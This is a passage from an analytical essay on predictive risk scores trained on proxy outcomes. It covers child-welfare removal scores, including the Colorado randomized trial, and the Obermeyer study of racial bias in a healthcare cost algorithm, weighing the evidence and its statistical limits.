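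The new data also reversed the accuracy comparison. In the original analysis, the hypothetical rule was more accurate than the staff (51.0 to 46.5 percent). In the new one, the staff were more accurate (50.4 to 48.4 percent), and Stapleton and colleagues no longer thought they could say which was better. Neither comparison is much evidence about children's safety, because both counted a decision to investigate as correct if the county removed the child within two years or somebody made another report within two months. The researchers compared this to judging players at "a game they are not actually playing".

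### When the tool showed the wrong score

From the launch until December 2017, a technical fault gave the tool incorrect values for some of its inputs, so screeners saw some miscalculated scores. The county could later calculate the scores they should have seen.

Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used this accident to study whether people notice when a model is wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they found that screeners changed their behavior after the tool arrived but were less likely to follow a score if it was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. De-Arteaga and her colleagues suspected that the screeners were comparing the scores with other information. Kawakami and colleagues later saw staff do this, although by then the county was using a different version of the tool.

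The study is good evidence that screeners do not follow a score blindly, but weaker evidence that they can correct for a mismatch between removal and danger. A score counted as wrong if it differed from the one the model should have shown, so the errors were in predicting removal, the proxy. Screeners had a good chance of catching these errors because they could look up many of the same records. For example, if the tool had left out a parent's long history with the agency, the screener could have found it in the database and wondered why the score was so low.

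A case file won't reveal a mismatch between removal and the goal it stands in for. If prejudice against disabled parents influenced past removals, for example, a disabled mother's score will be inflated, and nothing in her file will contradict it. To notice the problem, a screener would have to doubt the agency's past decisions as well as the calculation.

### What screeners say when the score appears

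People do not always act the way they say they do in interviews. One Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the score had never changed a recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener switch a recommendation from screen-out to screen-in after seeing a high score. The screener said, "I have to recommend it," but the score was not high enough to require an investigation.

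Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* by reading transcripts of the discussions. They studied 41 team meetings, covering 207 referrals, in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a removal score from 1 to 20. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see scores, and those teams were told to form an initial view before opening the score.

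When a score matched the teams' own view, they acknowledged it and moved on without ever criticizing it. They had little use for scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another described such scores as useless. Supervisors in Allegheny also had trouble using mid-range scores.

Next to the score, the Douglas County screen showed the share of children with that score who were likely to enter foster care within two years, so even a middling score was informative. That share was below 5 percent for scores under 9, and 35 percent for a score of 20. A team could have decided what chance of removal justified a visit and then checked whether a child's chance was that high, but the caseworkers only ever discussed the score itself.

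The way child welfare workers read the removal score is probably the clearest sign in the field studies that people mistake the proxy for the goal. Without the percentages, workers can easily forget that the score predicts removal. One caseworker said that a high score meant "there's a lot of risk factors". Others remembered the target, including one who expected a high score for a girl because she had been in placement before. So the mistake does seem to happen, but the transcripts cannot show how often.

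When a score contradicted the team's view, the caseworkers usually explained why the tool was wrong. They said it relied too heavily on a family's history or on particular risk factors such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. In one case a child had been hurt in a fight with their mother, and a caseworker guessed that without the family's earlier record the score "would be a 1". The criticism was reasonable because the tool did not use the current allegation. Some caseworkers also assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised a score, but the tool did not use criminal records.

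One team screened out a report of neglect despite a score of 19. A caseworker argued that the child was not malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually made it home from school. All of that can be true of a child who has a high chance of entering foster care within two years. The caseworker treated a long-term forecast as a measure of present danger and concluded that the score was too high because the child did not seem to be in much danger at the time. An Allegheny supervisor similarly reasoned that truancy does not put a teenager at high risk, so a high score in a truancy case must be wrong.

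Confusing the two time frames can therefore make people rely on a score too little or too much, though the field studies mostly show them relying on it too little. Another Allegheny supervisor worried that screeners might read a high score as a sign of immediate danger, but none of these studies clearly documents that happening.

In Douglas County, Eiermann and colleagues found only two referrals in which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team had planned to screen out an allegation of physical abuse. A score of 16 prompted a caseworker to return to the child's lacerations, which, going by the report, could have been a sign of abuse. In the other, the team saw no need for a second referral about alleged sexual abuse because the child already had an open one. After seeing a score of 20, they contacted the colleagues handling the open referral. Both teams used the score as a reason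 to look again at something they had passed over, rather than as proof of danger, which seems like a sensible way to use a forecast of removal.

The transcripts don't show whether the teams that ignored high scores were making a mistake, because the researchers did not follow what happened to the children. The tool left out the allegation in every case, yet the caseworkers mentioned this only when they disliked the result, so the omission may have been an excuse for ignoring the score. But people rarely explain why they agree with something, so the caseworkers' silence when they agreed with a score may mean very little.

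Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions, but their margin of error is wide enough that a child with a score of 20 could have had three times the odds of being investigated as a child with a score of 1. The data also come from one county in the tool's early days, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. However, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) found in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* that supervisors in Northampton County placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care when they could see a score. To learn whether ignoring a score harms children, researchers need to compare outcomes with and without it, as in the randomized trial of 4,681 families in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025).

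### When the score changes what counts as a good decision

Accounting researchers use the word *surrogation* for treating a measure as if it were the thing it measures. For example, a manager who wants satisfied customers may start to care about the satisfaction survey instead. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler found in *Lost in Translation* (2012) that people were more prone to this when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than when it depended on several.

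A risk score can have a related effect even on people who are not paid according to it. Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021). They recruited 2,140 members of the public for two simulated tasks. In one, participants decided whether to release defendants before trial, and in the other, whether to approve government loans. Only some participants saw a risk assessment. Both tasks involve more than avoiding risk, because jail takes away a defendant's freedom and a refused loan leaves an applicant without help.

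Green and Chen found that the assessment changed how much weight people gave to risk, as well as their estimates of it. In the pretrial task, participants who saw the assessment reacted more strongly to increases in the risk they perceived, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percent. In the loan task, they became more cautious overall, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3 percent. These shifts counteracted the potential benefits of more accurate predictions.

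In child protection, the equivalent would be a screener who gives more weight to the chance of removal, and less to the distress an investigation can cause, because only the chance of removal has a number attached. This would make an omitted payoff worse, since the forecast already leaves out the distress and the screener would then also give it less weight. So far the evidence for such a shift is only experimental. Green and Chen's participants were not professionals and their decisions affected no real defendants or applicants, so trained screeners might well behave differently.

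The field studies do show pressure in the same direction. Allegheny's staff knew that an analytics team held monthly meetings where it discussed how often staff overrode mandatory screen-ins. Nobody had told them what rate was acceptable, but some felt they had exceeded an unstated limit in certain months. Several said they sometimes went along with a score against their own judgment. Staff also had to explain overrides in writing, and those who used the explanation to question a score often felt that the reply merely defended it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes a similar burden at an agency studied for two years, where caseworkers had to do extra work to repair procedures that algorithms had disrupted.

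A screener who gives in to this pressure may still know that removal and danger are different, but new colleagues learn the job partly by watching such decisions. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, another study of hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had done the job before the tool existed. The newer workers may have learned from the tool what a good decision looks like, or they may just have had less experience to weigh against the scores.

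The county's evaluation of its screeners may be the closest thing to surrogation in the field. Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports that screeners are using the tool "effectively", since their decisions now match the predicted risk of removal more closely than before. This is an improvement if the risk of removal is a good measure of which children need an investigation, but that is in doubt. By this standard, a screener who correctly overrides a high score because the child is safe makes the county's results look worse.

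## Whether the removal score made children safer

If screeners' decisions match a removal score more closely after a county introduces it, that shows staff are using the score, but not whether children are safer. To find that out, researchers need to compare similar families with and without scores, using an outcome that the agency does not produce itself. *Better Together?*, a randomized trial by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, makes this comparison using children's hospital records.

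### The trial in Colorado

The trial ran in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. When a family was first reported during the trial, the software randomly assigned it to a group whose scores the screening team could see or to a control group whose scores were hidden. The family normally kept its assignment if it was reported again.

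The score came from the Centre for Social Data Analytics and, like the others, forecast removal on a scale of 1 to 20 without using the current allegation. A score of 1 meant a chance of removal below 0.5 percent, and a score of 20 meant a 48 percent chance. The teams, usually four to six social workers, heard the whole report before anyone opened the tool. They were free to ignore the score but usually at least looked at it, since their notes record it for 73 percent of the children whose scores they could see.

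Grimon and Mills counted the children's visits to any hospital in the state. They started 30 days after the report, because an investigation can itself send a child to a doctor. They had chosen six kinds of visit in advance, all of them associated with maltreatment:

| Type of hospital visit | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
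| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. All six outcomes improved, but none was statistically significant on its own at the conventional 5 percent level. For injuries, the standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent.

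The main result therefore uses an index of harm that combines all six counts. Grimon and Mills put the counts on a common scale, averaged them and expressed the result in standard deviations, a measure of how much children typically differ from one another. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams had access to the score (p = 0.046). Children who entered foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than children who did not. The improvement was about a ninth of that gap.

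Grimon and Mills had not specified in advance how they would combine the outcomes. Three other ways of combining them gave p-values of about 0.05, and a simple count of distinct visits gave 0.10. Much of the benefit may have gone to a small number of children. The share of children in the worst 1 percent of the index fell by 60 percent, or about 20 children. This difference is highly statistically significant, but they had not planned to test it.

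The paper reports these results inconsistently. Its introduction gives a 29 percent fall in injuries and a fall of 0.06 in the index, while its results section and conclusion give the smaller figures above. The larger figures appear to come from the 3,431 children who entered the trial in its first year, for whom the index fell by 0.06. The results section otherwise uses all 4,681 children because the researchers had not registered the smaller sample in advance. Looking at the smaller sample was reasonable because children who entered late had little time to turn up in a hospital, but 21 percent is the safer figure to quote.

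The developers' software also interfered with the randomization by overwriting the assignments of 238 children, whom the analysis leaves out, and later moving 80 children from the control group into the group with visible scores. Under the least favorable assumption about those 80, the index still falls by 0.04, but the p-value rises to 0.10. Together, the results make it likely that the score reduced harm, though a somewhat different analysis could have missed the effect.

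Injuries probably fell, but the county would have missed this if it had evaluated the tool with its own records. Removals, the proxy, were 0.3 percentage points more common with the score than without it, and repeat reports were slightly less common, but neither difference was significant. The trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals, so this is not evidence that the score had no effect on them.

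### Better decisions without following the score

Teams investigated about 30 percent of the children with or without the tool. A child with a score of 20 was no more likely to get a visit with the tool than without it, and in both groups the chance of a visit was about the same at every score. So the result can't be explained by teams investigating more children, or more of the children with high scores.

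It can make sense not to investigate a new report about a high-scoring child. Thirty percent of the children with the highest score had been through an investigation in the previous year, and many high-scoring children already had an open case, so another visit may add little for them. State law also limits what a team can do. It requires an investigation for some allegations whatever the score, and a bad family history does not justify one if the new report describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect.

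Grimon and Mills suggest that the teams may have chosen partly by how much a visit would help, which is different from how much danger a child is in. Y\*(0) is the harm a child will suffer if nobody visits, and Y\*(1) is the harm if somebody does. The *level of risk* is the expected value of Y\*(0). The *benefit from intervention* is the expected value of Y\*(0) − Y\*(1), the harm that a visit prevents.

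Suppose a county has two reports and only one free investigator. The first child has a 40 percent chance of serious harm, but a caseworker already sees the family every week, so another visit would only lower the chance to 38 percent. The second child has a 20 percent chance, which a visit would lower to 8 percent because nobody has yet noticed that the child's mother needs help. If the county ranks the reports by risk, it sends the investigator to the first child, even though a visit would reduce the second child's risk by 12 percentage points and the first child's by only 2. The removal score doesn't exactly measure either the risk or how much a visit would reduce it, because it predicts whether the county will remove the child after its usual mix of visits and help.

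We can't confirm from the trial that the teams were judging benefit, because nobody can observe the same child both with and without a visit. What Grimon and Mills could check was whether the teams were choosing different children, and several comparisons suggest that they were:

- Among the children whom teams screened out, the later harm index was 0.06 lower if the team had access to the score. Nobody investigated these children after that report, so the teams had probably become better at telling which ones were safe to leave. The result falls just short of significance at the 5 percent level.
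- Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6 percent otherwise. The investigators themselves did not routinely see scores.
- Among children scoring 16 to 20, teams without the tool tended to investigate those with *less* hospital-recorded harm in the previous six months. With the tool, that tendency disappeared, although the teams could not look up medical records.

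All three comparisons concern how much danger the children were in. They support a simpler explanation, that the teams got better at recognizing danger the score did not capture, whether or not they also thought about benefit. But sending investigators to children in more danger reduces average harm only if the visits help, so the trial is also indirect evidence that investigations can protect children.

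Grimon and Mills think the score helped the team notice things it leaves out because it summarized the family's history, which freed them to think about everything else. In the case of the boy with the bruised arm, the team might spend less time adding up old reports and more time considering whether the boyfriend has really moved out.

The teams' discussion notes give this idea some support. When teams had access to the score, the share of notes that mentioned siblings, other children or custody rose from 59 to 63 percent (p = 0.06), and the share that used words about timing, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose from 65 to 69 percent (p = 0.04). These changes are small, and a model trained to tell from the notes whether a team had access to the score did barely better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.55. The stronger clue is that nearly all of the benefit came from difficult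 reports, such as those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss or whose notes expressed uncertainty.

Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that any number would have helped, just by prompting the team to think about the family's past. If so, the choice of proxy hardly mattered, and a county might get much of the same benefit from a good one-page summary of the records. Either way, a score for the wrong outcome seems to have helped people who had more information than the model and treated its output as one piece of background.

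### Race and income

In the control group, Black, Hispanic and low-income children had higher levels of harm than other children, and girls had higher levels than boys. These gaps were 55 to 82 percent smaller when teams had the score, but none of the differences was statistically significant. An early draft reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to an error in how a statistical command handled their variables.

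They also found a large change in who was investigated. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than a non-Black child, and the gap nearly vanished with the tool. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison contained as few as 23. The change was not significant in the researchers' preregistered analysis, which used the whole 1-to-20 scale instead of splitting it at the median. A low score may well have reassured teams about some Black families, but this trial is too small to establish that.

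Allegheny County has much more data on this question, because about half of its reports involve a Black child. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared screening decisions before and after the tool's launch in 79,725 reports made between 2010 and 2019. Before the launch, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only White children. That gap then fell by 3.3 points. The gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half, though that estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level.

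Most of the change came from reports with scores of 18 to 20, where the software defaults to an investigation. It seems largely due to the county investigating more White families at high risk of removal. The overall gap in screening fell sharply in the first year and then partly returned, but the reduction among high-scoring reports lasted.

Rittenhouse and colleagues go further and argue that the tool improved the welfare of both Black and White children. Their main measure is the *false negative*, a report that the county screened out even though a child in it entered foster care within six months. False negatives fell by 22 percent for White children and 11 percent for Black children. But this measure still relies on the proxy, removal into foster care. Suppose a child would enter foster care whether or not the county investigated. If the tool leads a screener to investigate, the child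 no longer counts as a false negative, even though the outcome is the same. A fall in false negatives shows that screeners are better at anticipating removals, which the score was trained to predict.

The researchers acknowledge that their measure assumes the county removes only children who have been maltreated. They argue that any errors in removal decisions are unlikely to have changed when the county adopted the tool. Even if that's true, the measure misses children who are in danger but are not removed. The study is good evidence that the tool narrowed a racial gap in the county's decisions, but much weaker evidence about whether it made children safer.

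The tool's developers had some part in each of these studies. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan still work with Allegheny County and disclose interests in a data consulting company. Grimon and Mills did not build the Colorado tool, but the developers' center randomized the trial and supplied the scores, and the trial was part of a research program that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead. The developers' involvement is less of a concern in the trial because it used hospital records, and neither the developers nor the county decided what the hospitals recorded.

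### A county where the effect faded

Vaithianathan also co-wrote the least encouraging of the recent studies, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026). It examined a large county in the western United States that introduced a removal score in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, the county's system could show the score to teams that met in the morning but not to those that met in the afternoon.

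Access to the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports and somewhat more likely to choose a less formal investigation for them. It had little effect on how teams handled reports with high scores. The effects were strongest in the first months and then shrank, even though teams seemed to consult the tool more often over time. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff had either learned from the tool or begun to disregard it. In the Colorado trial, by contrast, the benefit was about the same size for children who joined in the first three quarters of the sample. It disappeared for the last quarter, but those children also had the shortest follow-up.

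The study has about 130,000 observations, each representing one child in one report, but its main estimates use only 6,845. It was meant to compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed when the tool was introduced. That required knowing which decisions before the launch were made in the morning, and the county's timestamps were too unreliable to establish this. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent, but nobody knows how much of that difference existed before.

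The study also does not settle whether children were safer. It has no hospital data, and its results on repeat reports conflict. In one comparison, children whose teams used the tool were less likely to be the subject of another report within two years. In another, they were more likely to be, at 56 percent compared with 51 percent. Teams also chose when to use the tool, so they may have opened it for the more worrying cases.

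Haim and Vaithianathan nevertheless conclude that a policy based on the score would have outperformed the staff. They propose that counties consider investigating every high-scoring report unless the team gives a reason not to. But the score outperformed the staff only at predicting removal, and the teams in the Colorado trial seem to have protected children better without prioritizing high-scoring reports.

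### What would happen if counties followed the score

Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. The law ruled out testing this directly, so they reconstructed it from the control group:

1. If the workers and the score would have made the same decision about a child, they used the harm that the hospitals recorded.
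2. If the workers had investigated a child whom the score would have left out, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit. This favors the score.
3. If the score would have picked a child whom the workers had left out, they subtracted a benefit from the harm the child suffered. They used the same benefit for every child and tried a range of sizes.

Workers who could see the score did better than the score alone unless the assumed benefit was at least a full standard deviation, about twice the gap in harm between children in foster care and other children. But the difference was not statistically significant, so the two could be equally good. The third step also ignores the possibility that high-scoring children have less to gain from another visit, in which case following the score would do worse than estimated. Following the score would also have meant investigating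 more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did.

The researchers repeated the exercise with an imaginary "oracle" that ranked children perfectly by the harm they went on to suffer. Even this oracle did better than the workers only if an investigation reduced harm by more than half a standard deviation. A county that could perfectly predict harm instead of removal would therefore still have to work out which children an investigation would help.

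A less drastic policy is to let workers decide most cases but require an investigation above a threshold score. In the control group, children with a score of 20 whom the teams had screened out went on to have an index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a mandatory visit might have helped many of them. When teams could see the scores, the figure was 0.1. The teams had apparently found most of these children without a threshold, so adding one would have achieved much less. The difference between the two figures is uncertain (p = 0.07).

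The evidence from Allegheny County is more favorable to thresholds. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compares children just above the cutoff for a default investigation with children just below it, who should be similar in most other ways. Those above the cutoff had fewer injuries and more preventive care in the following two months. The improvement seemed to come from the investigation itself, not from removing the child, though investigations also made it more likely that a parent went to jail. Neither of the tool's lead developers co-wrote this study, and unlike the research on false negatives, it measures children's health.

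So a default can protect some children even where screeners already have a score. But the comparison covers only children near the cutoff, so it doesn't measure what another visit does for a child with the highest score whose caseworker already knows the family. In an evaluation of its second model, Allegheny County (2023) found that it investigated many more reports under the high-risk protocol, while the share of investigated children whose families it accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points. Other policy changes may explain part of the fall, because acceptance also declined after investigations that the law requires. Still, the fall is a reason to doubt that every additional high-scoring family needed the county's services.

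The Colorado result may also depend on how that county works. Its teams discussed each report for about 20 minutes on average, had helped to design the tool, and knew that it did not take the allegation into account. The score did not set a default decision, and the teams could disregard it without a supervisor's approval. The trial did not test giving the same score to a single hurried screener or making it binding.

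## Medical spending as a stand-in for medical need

Hospitals are better placed to check the scores they use than counties, which cannot check a removal score directly against danger. Hospital records include diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used such records to compare a widely used commercial risk score with how ill the patients were.

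A large academic hospital used the score to fill its high-risk care management program. Such programs give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments with a primary care doctor, to try to prevent crises. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3 percent. For the rest of the top 45 percent, it sent information to each patient's doctor and asked the doctor to consider enrollment. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools like this to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

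The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, which list diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the next. The developers had excluded race from the inputs.

### Why cost seemed a sensible target

Insurers record every patient's costs to the dollar, and sick people usually cost more because they need more care. The programs are also partly meant to save money, and it seems natural to look for savings among patients who are about to become expensive. The manufacturer followed industry practice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used scores, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Nonprofit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had built similar tools.

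Obermeyer and colleagues doubted the argument from savings. They wrote that care management does not reduce costs across the board. It mostly prevents sudden deteriorations that lead to emergency visits and hospital stays, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Such a program needs to find people heading for an avoidable crisis, and these are not always the people whose care will be expensive. A planned hip replacement, for example, is expensive, but a nurse's phone calls won't prevent it.

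Health systems also assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the program. Without that assumption, they would have to estimate how much the program would help each patient. Child protection teams face the same difficulty when they have two worrying reports and only one available investigator.

### Equal scores, unequal health

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues took patients with the same score and compared their health and spending in the year that the score was supposed to predict:

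| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, at the cutoff for automatic selection | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Spending, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Spending, in the top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

At the cutoff, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. But their spending was only 3 or 4 percent higher in the two comparisons above. The score was well *calibrated* for cost, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score had about the same spending. A developer who tested it for racial bias by comparing predicted with actual costs would have found very little bias.

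A score that accurately predicts cost can still be a poor measure of need. In a hypothetical example, two women both have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and depression. The first is White, lives near a specialist clinic and goes whenever her doctor refers her. Her care costs $9,000 a year. The second is Black, works shifts and lives two bus rides away, so she skips some appointments, and her care costs $7,200. The program enrolls everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, so if its predictions are accurate, it enrolls only the first woman.

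A model that predicted both costs to the dollar would enroll the first woman and leave out the second, although they have the same four conditions. It would do this even without data on race, because last year's claims already show that the second woman gets less care. If a typical White patient with three conditions also costs $7,200, the second woman gets the same score as healthier patients. A program that ranked patients by their number of conditions would treat the two women alike.

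The invented gap of $1,800 is close to the real one. Obermeyer and colleagues found that care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. When they compared patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap was $1,144. With that gap, the second woman's care would cost $7,856, and she would still miss the cutoff.

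Black patients at the hospital cost 12 percent more on average than White patients ($8,442 compared with $7,540), but had 58 percent more active chronic conditions (1.9 compared with 1.2). Comparing average costs alone would have hidden the fact that less was spent on Black patients relative to their illness.

All of these patients had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may have trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, that some Black patients distrust the health system, and that some doctors treat Black patients differently. In one trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. In the Obermeyer study itself, Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as we would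 expect if they often got treatment late.

### What changes when the target changes

The best-known figures from the study are that Black patients made up 17.7 percent of the automatically selected group and would have made up 46.5 percent without the bias. The second figure comes from a simulation that repeatedly swapped a White patient just above the cutoff with a Black patient just below it if the Black patient was sicker, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The simulation compared patients by the conditions they turned out to have, which no hospital knows in advance. The 46.5 percent figure therefore measures the size of the problem, and a hospital should not expect to reach it by retraining its model.

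A separate experiment is a better guide to what retraining can do. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way and on the same inputs, but with different targets: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They then looked at the 3 percent of patients whom each model ranked highest, and calculated what share of the whole population's costs and conditions those patients accounted for:

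| Trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that the three models otherwise performed similarly, but this slightly understates the result. The model trained on conditions found about 40 percent more of the illness than the model trained on total cost, about a quarter less of the total spending, and almost exactly as much of the avoidable spending. A hospital that wanted to prevent emergencies would therefore have lost almost nothing by switching.

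Doctors made the final enrollment decisions for most patients and could have noticed when someone was sicker than the score implied, but they hardly changed the outcome. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same number of people from each band of scores but chosen them at random, 18.3 percent would have been Black. Obermeyer and colleagues say that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but a difference of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.83). If the hospital had picked the patients with the worst predicted health within each band, 26.9 percent would have been Black. A second look focused on health could therefore have corrected much of the bias, even with the cost score still in place.

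After finishing, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own national data set of 3.7 million commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then used the same data and training process to predict an index that combined health and cost, instead of future cost. The excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

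This is an impressive result for a change of label, but the test favored the new target. That target included health, and success was measured by counting health conditions, so we should expect a large improvement. This was also a first test on existing records, and the researchers hoped to build the improvements into a later version of the software. It would take a trial like the one in Colorado to find out whether patients chosen this way end up healthier.

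### Recorded illness is a proxy too

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) generalize from this case in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, whose title adapts that of Steven Kerr's 1975 essay. They argue that algorithms trained on badly measured proxies can reproduce racial bias and spread it on a larger scale, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others.

If developers train a model on too few Black patients, it will probably predict their costs badly, and checking its accuracy by race will reveal the problem. The care management score passed that kind of check, and training it on more claims would only have made its predictions of the unequal spending more accurate.

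In a talk, Mullainathan (2021) called the label the "proximal cause" and asked why anyone had chosen costs instead of health. Convenience is surely part of the answer. Claims data already contain costs as a single number, while health has many dimensions, and someone has to decide which ones to count and then extract them from the records.

But the number of chronic conditions in a patient's records also depends on access to care, because a condition counts only if the patient sees a doctor who diagnoses it and enters a code. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) retells an example from earlier work by Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who looked for the factors in medical records that best predicted a stroke. Several of the strongest made no medical sense, including accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies. A stroke appeared in the records only if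 the patient went to a doctor, got the right tests and received a billing code for it, so the model was largely picking out people who used a lot of health care.

If the second woman in the example has undiagnosed kidney disease, her record shows three conditions instead of four, and a program with a cutoff at four would leave her out again. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) points out, in discussing the 2019 study, that removing racial bias from one proxy for health does not guarantee that other proxies are free of it.

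I still expect a count of conditions to be less distorted than spending, because the count depends mainly on whether a doctor diagnoses the patient, while spending also depends on how much treatment follows. If Black patients are also diagnosed less often, the count understates how sick they are, and the real gap at the cutoff was larger than the recorded 4.8 versus 3.8 conditions.

Obermeyer and colleagues also compared test readings, which, unlike diagnoses, do not depend on a doctor's choice of billing code. At the same score, Black patients had worse readings for blood pressure, blood sugar, cholesterol, kidney function and anemia. Judging by earlier studies, the difference in long-term blood sugar implied 30 percent higher mortality. Somebody has to order a test, however, and if doctors mostly tested Black patients who already seemed ill, the readings would exaggerate the gap. The finding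 that Black patients were sicker is more convincing because it appears in both diagnoses and test readings, which could err in opposite directions.

Neither measure captures everything relevant to the program. A count of conditions gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as failing kidneys, and it does not show which patients a nurse could help.

### Reanalyses and continued use

Obermeyer and his coauthors offered other organizations free help removing bias from their algorithms, according to NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, from the Center for Applied AI at Mullainathan's university, Chicago Booth, tells organizations to write down what an ideal algorithm would predict before they touch any data. Obermeyer and his coauthors report in Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it* that they later found bias in a wide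 range of other algorithms, nearly all of it from biased proxies.

It is unclear how many health systems still rank patients by predicted spending. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes the use of cost data to identify high-risk patients as common, but doesn't count the systems that do it. Researchers also still use spending to judge risk scores. *Improving Risk Stratification Using AI and Social Determinants of Health* tested a model that included the social circumstances of 61,850 Medicaid members, and compared it with an older score on spending among the top 5 percent of patients. The data are from 2018 and 2019, so they are weak evidence about current practice. But the study shows that a developer can add information about poverty to a model and still judge it by how well it finds expensive patients.

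Later researchers have mostly used the 2019 case to test methods. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines which inputs to give a model that predicts spending. More information normally improves predictions, but when the label is biased, it can make predictions of need worse. Suppose that patients who live far from a clinic are slightly sicker than their records suggest but cost less because they go less often. Adding distance to the model would make it predict cost more accurately but rank patients by need less accurately. Developers should leave an input out if, given everything else in the model, it is associated with the proxy in one direction and with the goal in the other. To check this, they need some measure of the goal, and if they have one for enough patients, they could train on it instead.

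A 2025 reanalysis, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, used a method called AEquity to compare the same three targets as the original experiment. It concludes that 1,024 records, balanced by race, are enough to identify the least biased target, which would be useful to a small hospital that cannot repeat the full study. However, the reanalysis used the public version of the 2019 data set, which is synthetic because the real records are confidential. The manufacturer's check on 3.7 million patients therefore remains the stronger confirmation of the original finding.

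### How US regulators have responded

According to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, Congress asked a federal health research agency in 2020 to review "race- and ethnicity-based algorithms". That description fits a formula that adjusts kidney test results for Black patients, but it fits the care management score less well because that score did not use race.

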